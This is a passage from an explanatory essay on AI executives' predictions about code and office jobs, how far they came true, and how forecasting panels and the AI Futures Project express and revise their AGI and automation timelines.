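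In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* scored the prediction on a more generous reading, in which Amodei meant only his own company. Amodei had just told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Anthropic has since published its own figures, including one for May 2026 in *When AI builds itself* and another in the prospectus for its share sale, which Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*.

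| Period | Source | What it counts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonar | Committed code | 42% |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research | Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% |
| January to March 2026 | DX | Code merged without major human rewrites | 27.4% |
| April to June 2026 | DX | The same | 51.9% |
| May to July 2026 | JetBrains | Code written entirely by agents | About 47% |
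| May 2026 | Anthropic | Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% |
| September 2026 | Montoro | "Contributions" to Anthropic's code | Over 90% |

The prediction therefore came true at Anthropic, probably between May and September 2026. That is 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it, and up to a year past its six-month limit. Across the industry, it had still not come true by the summer of 2026, although DX's figure nearly doubled in one quarter.

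The dates are approximate because the sources count different things. DX's figure for early 2026 is lower than Sonar's from the previous autumn, though AI surely did not write less code in between. The prospectus does not define "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic's figure for May is conservative, since the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. In January, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026).

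Even a correct figure for AI's share of code is a poor measure of how much human work AI has taken over, because AI also increases the amount of code. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and still writes 100 while Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that volume, Claude could write 87.5% of the code without replacing any that people used to write. It did replace some, since one employee had not written any code for about five months.

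Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The prospectus later put code output for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output may have jumped that much in a few months, but the prospectus figure is for the average engineer and the earlier figure is for the typical one, so a few people running many agents could account for part of the difference.

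Amodei did not expect programmers to lose their jobs once AI wrote 90% of code. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying that "you need just as many software engineers" at that point, and possibly more. In September 2025 he complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers.

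Fortune reports that he made a larger claim in January 2026, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, so "most or all" looks unlikely by the January 2027 deadline, at least for the industry as a whole. He again said "may", which would let him call the prediction reasonable whatever happens.

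### Office jobs, 2025 and 2026

The deadline for Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs is May 2030 at the earliest. His forecast of 10–20% unemployment is the easier half to check. The US rate was 4.1% in October 2026, so it would have to rise by about six points in three and a half years to reach 10%. It rose almost that much between spring 2007 and autumn 2009 because of a financial crisis, which means the forecast could come true without AI being the cause.

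No official statistic can settle the other part of Amodei's prediction, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The closest measure is ADP's payroll data, which show a much smaller loss so far among young workers in exposed occupations. Retellings also make the prediction harder to score. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, says Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, rather than half of entry-level ones.

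Suleyman's deadline is closer, between February and August 2027. A checker would have to decide what he meant by "most of those tasks will be fully automated." If he meant that AI can produce work as good as a professional's on well-specified tasks, OpenAI could have declared the prediction true in March 2026, a month after he made it, when GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of its GDPval comparisons. If he meant that firms will have stopped using people for most of those tasks, the adoption data give no sign that this will happen by August 2027.

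In his June clarification, Suleyman changed the word "jobs" and also shifted his prediction from automation to augmentation. Mousicos reports that he now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks. Anyone scoring his prediction in August 2027 will therefore get different results from his February and June statements, and should probably record both.

Sam Altman's earlier predictions had no dates, so they cannot be proved wrong. In 2019 he said that AI would probably replace most of the jobs people do today, and in July 2025 he said that "entire categories of jobs will disappear" (both quoted in Virk (2026), *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs*). In May 2026, in an interview at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event, he said he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" and that his intuitions "were just off".

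He admitted his mistake more plainly than most executives do, but he never said how much impact he had expected, so nobody can work out how far off he was. His admission was about employment, the last of the four steps from capable AI to job replacement. It gives no reason to think he had overestimated the models, which were improving faster that spring than most forecasters had expected.

### Acting on a forecast

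Some firms and workers make decisions before anyone can check a prediction. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said in 2025 that AI would "replace literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States. rawveg's *Removed by a Forecast* recounts that in June 2026 Ford disclosed that it had relied too heavily on AI in quality control and had spent about three years, including 2025, bringing in around 350 veteran engineers to repair the results.

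Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly believed it could get a high-quality product by feeding its design requirements to AI. Ford kept the AI, and the 350 engineers rebuilt the data that went into it, reviewed designs every week, trained junior staff and checked the automated systems. The software needed knowledge that the engineers had and the company had not written down. Some of the engineers had worked at Ford before and others had worked at suppliers, so 350 is not the number of people Ford had replaced with AI. But the case does show that an employer misjudged whether a system would work reliably on Ford's products.

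Hiring again is harder when people have already chosen other careers. The New Republic's writer, a medical resident, knows at least a few people who did so because of the predictions about radiology. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries the same fears will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage. A hospital can readvertise a post within weeks, but a student who decided against radiology in 2017 would need five or six years of training to fill it.

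Forecasts can also reduce entry-level hiring, as Axios's rule for new positions might. In payroll records, a firm that hires no juniors because AI already does their work looks the same as a firm that hires none because it expects AI to do the work next year. The second firm may start hiring again if AI improves less than it expected. Forecasts could therefore account for part of the fall in young workers' employment, but the records don't show how much.

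### Incentives and memory

Most of these speakers sell AI, and Redwood Research points out that Amodei also had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing fast. Redwood puts little trust in his offhand remarks about numbers but believes specific claims in Anthropic's official documents. The same rule makes sense for the 90% figure. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a share prospectus, so the September number deserves more trust than the same number in an interview, even without a definition.

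The milder statements of 2026 also serve the speakers' commercial interests. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman all softened their claims about jobs within about six weeks in May and June, while capabilities were accelerating. They may have been responding to employment data that showed no broad losses. But their customers also had nervous employees, and a company selling an assistant to a law firm has reason to tell the lawyers they will keep their jobs. Readers can't tell from the statements which reason mattered more.

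Famous predictions are also a poor sample. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judged twelve predictions about 2025 and marked one correct and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive. By contrast, the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey for the same year were more often too low than too high.

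Failed predictions are also easier to remember than accurate ones. One social media user predicted in 2025 that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. That autumn, Manus had the top score on the Remote Labor Index, at 2.5%. The same year, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models could work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, at a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026. Schrittwieser's prediction is much less famous than Hinton's, partly because journalists mark the anniversaries of failed forecasts rather than accurate ones.

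Collections of dated predictions rarely include predictions that little will change, so the failures of those predictions go uncounted. For example, a manager who assumed in early 2025 that AI would not be writing most of a company's code within two years would have been wrong about Anthropic, but few people announce such an assumption or set a deadline for it.

Redwood Research worries that criticism like its own will discourage executives from making checkable predictions, and says it will go out of its way to praise those who make them. It suggests forecasts with clear criteria for the next three to twelve months, for example of which software tasks AI will be able to do without help and how much it will speed up a company's engineers. Amodei's prediction about code would have met that standard if he had named the company and said he was counting merged lines.

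## How forecasters express and revise their uncertainty

Organisations that forecast regularly already do what Redwood Research recommends to executives. They set the criteria for resolving a question before anyone answers it, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and combine many people's answers. They later repeat the question so readers can see who has changed their mind. These habits let readers see how unsure the forecasters are, though they don't make AI easier to predict.

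### Asking the same panel twice

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Because people use that term in many ways, the institute defined it as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

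The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out that condition. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, passing 50% in the late 2050s.

Nine months earlier, in the first round, the institute had asked panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The institute repeated the question in the spring. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved further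 up and 11% further down.

A panel that revises its forecasts slowly can fall behind events. The median expert gave even odds that, by 2030, a model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Anthropic's Mythos preview, which METR added to its results during the survey, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away, which would take five months at the fast rate and less than ten at the slow one, so even the slow trend reaches the milestone in early 2027. METR's 80% figures are rough, and the experts may have expected the trend to flatten, but those figures determine how the question resolves.

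### Economists' forecasts for jobs

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about AI capabilities and the economy in the same survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours on average. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to correct for the low response, but the weights can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who finished.

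The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. A capability counts only if AI delivers it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so in the rapid scenario the first two of the four steps to job replacement have already happened.

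On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for the United States.

| Measure | 2030, all things considered | 2030, slow scenario | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
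| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is closer to the bottom of Amodei's 10–20% range than its 6% unemployment rate suggests, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The first two rows together imply that about 58.4% of adults would have a job in 2030 in the slow scenario and about 55.7% in the rapid one. The US civilian population aged 16 and over is about 270 million, so the difference is about 7 million jobs. By comparison, raising unemployment from 4.1% to 10% would put about 10 million people out of work. The economists think the rapid scenario is unlikely, however.

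If progress is rapid, the economists expect white-collar jobs, which made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, to make up 20–21% in both 2030 and 2050. They expect blue-collar work to shrink much more, which doesn't support the idea that AI will replace office workers first. The superforecasters expect the white-collar share to fall to 16% by 2050 in the same scenario.

Karger and colleagues combined the individual ranges in two ways. Suppose one economist expects growth of 1–3% and another expects 3–5%. Averaging the low ends and averaging the high ends gives 2–4%, which is no wider than either economist's range. Pooling the two distributions gives roughly 1–5%, because it also includes their disagreement. With the economists' actual forecasts of growth to 2030, the first method gives 1.0–4.0% and the second 0.7–4.6%. They use the first method for their main results, because a pool of well-calibrated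 forecasts is not well calibrated, and the second to study disagreement.

In the pooled forecasts of unemployment in 2030, 81% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Another 15% comes from disagreement among economists about the effects of AI within a scenario. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for less than 4%, and disagreement about it for 0.2%.

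A rough calculation shows why the last two shares are so small. The economists' median for unemployment is about one point higher in the rapid scenario, which they give a 14% chance. Uncertainty about whether that scenario will happen adds about 0.12 (0.14 × 0.86 × 1²) to the variance. The total variance is about 6.4, since the standard deviation is about 2.5 points.

If the economists are right, even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would hardly narrow a forecast of national unemployment. That would seriously weaken the view that doubts about capability are the main reason to doubt claims about jobs. Cunningham (2025), whom Karger and colleagues cite, concluded instead that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different things under the same scenario, and that the historical data on the survey screen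 may have drawn forecasts towards past values. A forecast about bookkeepers depends more directly on what AI can do, such as keeping books, than a forecast of national unemployment, which also depends on recessions and much else.

### RAND's advice on forecasts

The results of very large surveys can also shift abruptly. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in just one year, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

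Their advice is to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for several plausible futures, as defence planners do. Because every measure of AI has flaws, they recommend tracking several at high frequency, such as time horizons, scores on privately held tests and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a particular policy, because a bare probability doesn't tell an official what a decision would achieve. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and the RAND team checked it.)

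### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes each author's forecast dates and explains why they change. Its main milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This choice is hypothetical, so AI could reach the milestone without anyone losing a job.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
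|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December dates were later than those in AI 2027. In July 2025, Lifland had already pushed his forecast to a later date, after the project corrected errors in its earlier model and evidence emerged that AI tools were slowing developers down. He did so again that autumn, when the new model's first results came in.

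Some newspapers made the change look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project complained that reporters had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. In April 2025, his most likely year for the rapid self-improvement in the scenario was 2027, but his median was 2028, and other authors had later medians, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The median is later than the most likely year because AI progress could take decades longer than expected but can't be decades early. Four newspapers also presented Lifland's dates, which the project's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's.

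In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. Starting from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours that spring, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is about 12 doublings away. That takes 66 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months and 48 if it takes four. Lowering the requirement to one year saves about six more months. So the faster doubling time moves the date three times as far as the lower requirement. (The project's own dates are earlier than these because its model also counts the speed-up from AI doing AI research.)

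By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other methods. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extends uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every *D* months, going from an uplift of *u* to *U* takes *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months. Kokotajlo's medians were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

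The formula's result depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. METR's developer data implied an uplift of as little as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and starting there gives spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the methods aren't independent, because he chose the inputs for all of them and each feeds the same underlying model. He and his co-authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

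The ranges differ far more than the medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland had lengthened his forecast to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the model behind AI 2027, and now thinks he was right to. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

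From August, the dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters found that they had never settled whether they were allowing for a government slowdown, and decided to leave it out. Anyone using their dates to predict what will happen to jobs has to add their own estimate of the risk of a slowdown.

In November Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast again. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated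 that AI was responsible for a 1.7-times speed-up, far more than they had expected from their own model.

They then made new forecasts in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each benchmark point on research speed | July to December 2027 |
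| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

For the last method, the forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and discarded every run that did not reach a speed-up of about 1.7 by November 2026. This is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but almost all the runs were discarded, so the result comes from a small and unusual minority. The forecasters also looked for reasons why the model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The February date therefore depends on a model that they believe contains an unidentified error.

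### Are people updating too quickly?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR's assessment, then changed his mind. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. The objection that matters most for jobs is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is only one occupation. To become better than experts in other fields, AI may need slow-to-collect data from those fields. The METR report has no evidence on the step from AI research to other fields, so it gives little support to the 35–65% forecast about all white-collar work.

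Tadepalli also thinks AI gets too much credit for the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. He cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental compute multiplies overall progress by 1.24. He thinks Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more compute as they became more productive. Some of that growth would still be an indirect effect of AI, since the company would have had less reason to buy the extra compute otherwise.

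He also finds the reported productivity gains implausible. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose AI. His figures imply that one researcher working seven times as fast is worth 7², or 49, ordinary ones, because speeding up one person helps more than adding people who work in parallel. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to keep the newest models, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared those models with GPT-5.2, which was less than a year old, rather than with no AI. The 1.3 therefore leaves out whatever AI had already contributed, and it describes a different company.

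He also cites Google's recovery as evidence. Google's recent Gemini models have closed much of the public gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be surprising if a lead in internal AI now determined which company was ahead.

Lifland and colleagues argue in their defence that forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. How far they should move can be calculated. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance to an automated coder by June 2027. A superhuman researcher is harder to build, so he presumably gave it less than 20% by the end of that year, or odds of less than one to four. "Likely" in November means odds of at least one to one. To justify the change, the new evidence must be at least four times as probable if the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. If Tadepalli's alternative explanations cut that ratio to two, the probability should rise only to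 about 33%, even from 20%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction in which others have revised their forecasts but worries that some now treat 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many people are making revisions they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the pace of their work for months.

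Tadepalli calls people's updates suspiciously asymmetric. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move a date earlier, they should move it now. The project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the 2026 revisions are weak evidence that the forecasters reacted too slowly. They are no evidence that the forecasters refuse to move dates later, which they did in 2025.

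Individual forecasters can also be unsure of their own numbers. One commenter on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through them again, he found he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, but said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### One claim, step by step

Someone claims that by the end of 2028, US firms will employ a fifth fewer bookkeepers because AI does the work. The table gives invented low and high estimates for the four steps to show the arithmetic. Its first row combines the first two, capability and reliability.

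| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work reliably | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Enough firms adopt it, if it can | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| They cut that many jobs, if they adopt it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The whole claim | 0.6% | 18% | 30 |

The whole claim has a probability between 0.6% and 18%, a 30-fold spread. Capability accounts for a factor of three, so even a perfect forecast of whether AI could do the work would leave a tenfold spread from the other two steps. In this example, most of the uncertainty is about what employers will do.

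The extremes require every estimate to be low or every estimate to be high. If each true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the steps are independent, the product has an 80% chance of falling between about 1.6% and 7%. But the steps are probably linked. If AI greatly exceeds what bookkeeping requires, it needs less checking, so more firms will adopt it and cut jobs. If it reaches that level in 2027 instead of late 2028, firms also have an extra year to act. A capability forecast is therefore more informative than the factor of three suggests.

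Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who splits each row into two and assigns 0.7 to each part gets 0.7⁶, or 12%, without any new evidence about bookkeeping. The chain also leaves out firms that stop hiring because of a forecast, and their decisions don't depend on the first row.

### Where the argument is weaker

With the invented numbers, someone who says that AI will not take a fifth of bookkeeping jobs by 2028 has an 82–99% chance of being right. But if their reason is that AI won't be able to keep books, that reason has only a 10–70% chance of being true. They could be right about 2028 for a false reason and then be wrong about 2032.

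Saying that no occupation will have a large loss is also a stronger claim than saying that one particular occupation won't. Suppose 20 occupations each have a 3% chance of a large loss. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one such loss would be 46%. They aren't independent, because the same models would be doing the work, so the true figure is lower. But someone who doubts every individual claim could still consistently expect at least one to come true.

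Where today's models can already do the work, the capability probability in the first row of the table becomes 1, and the probability of the whole claim ranges from 2% to 20%. Elsewhere, the value of a better capability forecast depends on the other two rows. If both are at their low values, raising the capability probability from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the probability of the whole claim from 0.6% to 1.8%. If both are at their high values, it rises from 6% to 18%. An employer planning next year's hiring could ignore the first increase but probably not the second.

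A small chance of a large loss can justify preparing for it. Suppose a retraining programme costs $2 billion to set up and would save $40 billion if many workers lost their jobs. The programme is worth setting up if the probability of those job losses is above 5%. Karger and colleagues make a similar argument about their rapid scenario. They write that officials can't plan only for the median, because economists also see a chance of a much deeper fall in the number of people working. The pooled forecasts for that scenario give about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work by 2050.

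Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers choose triggers for action in advance. Officials would drop the assumption of slow progress if, for example, AI could complete multi-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. METR's 27-hour time horizon is shorter than a working week and refers to a 50% success rate, so the first trigger has not been met. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two working weeks around May 2027. For workforce policy, though, Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait and respond to job losses they observe.

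Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) quotes the economists' warning against waiting: "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation." Payroll data would reveal a large loss of jobs within months, but a government that started designing a programme then would be late in helping the first people affected.

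Existing programmes suggest that preparation need not be expensive. Karger and colleagues cite a study finding that US aid for workers displaced by foreign trade shortened unemployment by about four months and paid for itself. About 72% of the economists in their survey support retraining for workers displaced by AI, though they thought the government was unlikely to introduce it by the end of 2026. Legislators could pass the rules now and tie the payments to actual job losses, so that the scheme would cost little if the forecast losses didn't happen.
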